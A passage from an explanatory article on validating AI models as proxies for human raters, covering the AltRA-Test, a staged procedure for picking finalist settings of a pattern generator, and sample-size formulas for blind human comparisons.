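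The t-test treats the items as independent and needs at least 30 of them. The procedure also needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which crowdworkers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this last requirement. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. If agreement among people is 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the model included may fall no lower than 0.34. The test repeats this on random resamples of the items and passes the model if the fall stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

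When prompted to reason step by step, 18 current models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Results varied greatly by task, from every model passing on one set of restaurant reviews to none passing on a set about persuasion. On an image dataset with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

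Judgments of taste are a harder case. On most of the datasets in which people chose between generated outputs, their agreement was below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test there, because a model that answers at random can pass once agreement drops below 0.1. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the people on the panel.

The test by Calderon and colleagues has another drawback for rater proxies. They prove that the ideal model under this test always gives the majority's answer. Such a proxy never contradicts itself and could hide overoptimization, as the single GPT-4 prompt did in AlpacaFarm. A stricter version of the AltRA-Test rejects models that make the panel either less consistent or too consistent, so it suits a proxy that has to behave like a fallible customer.

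### From 50 settings to a few

None of these checks shows which setting people will prefer, so some of the human budget has to go to a direct comparison. The wallpaper developer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask a few people to rate some patterns twice, and give the tuning proxy a similar rate and pattern of changed answers.
2. Run all 50 settings on this proxy and keep the best ten, along with the default setting that the program would have had without tuning.
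3. Run these again on a second proxy that played no part in the tuning and has different features, pretraining and training ratings. This is cross-simulator testing with only the test rater changed.
4. Vary the rater. Try one without errors, one with twice as many, one that confuses similar patterns, and a few with quite different favourites. Drop any setting that does well only with a narrow range of raters.
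5. Take about three finalists and the default to people, who train the program themselves and then judge the results.

Having people compare several finalists is better than simply taking the proxy's top-ranked setting. In the earlier example with 50 settings, taking the top-ranked setting gained 4.5 points with people on average. If people could identify the best of the proxy's top three without error, the gain would be about 5.8 points, and with the top five about 6.2.

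The default shows whether tuning was worth the trouble, which the DeepDrummer study could not establish.

Each person should try the settings in a random order. The training sessions have to stay separate because each setting learns from its own ratings, but the final patterns can appear in one shuffled, unlabeled sequence, as in DeepDrummer's blind phase. The person running the session should not know which setting is which either.

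### How many people this takes

For two settings that people like at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent ratings needed per setting is approximately

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 37% from 54%, the rates in DeepDrummer's blind phase, takes about 130 ratings per setting. Because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, distinguishing 50% from 54% takes about 2,440 ratings per setting.

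Thirty ratings from Ines give less information than one rating each from 30 customers. If she is generous, all 30 are likely to be high, and if her training session happened to go well, all 30 patterns benefit. When each person gives m ratings and any two ratings from the same person have correlation r, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many ratings as with one per person. With 30 ratings per person and a modest correlation of 0.1, that factor is 3.9. Detecting the larger difference then takes about 17 people per setting, and detecting the smaller one takes about 320.

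Having the same people try both settings removes the effect of general generosity. What remains is that people differ in which setting suits them. If the standard deviation of this personal difference is τ, the number of people needed is about

7.85 × ((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/m + τ²) / (p₁ − p₂)².

With 30 ratings per person in each setting and τ at 15 percentage points, 11 people are enough to detect the 17-point difference, but detecting the 4-point difference takes about 190. Even with unlimited ratings from each person, the 4-point difference would take 110 people. Once each person gives a fairly large number of ratings per setting, the developer should spend money on more people instead of longer sessions. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of τ.

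If each person compares the default with one of three finalists, correcting for the three comparisons raises the number of people needed from 11 to about 14 per finalist, or 42 in all. Each person gives 80 training ratings and 30 test ratings for each of the two settings, so the trial takes 9,240 ratings, or about 19 hours at DeepDrummer's pace. This is enough to show whether a finalist is much better or much worse than the default. Distinguishing two finalists that differ by 4 points would take almost 42,000 ratings, twice as many as the full search the developer used a proxy to avoid.
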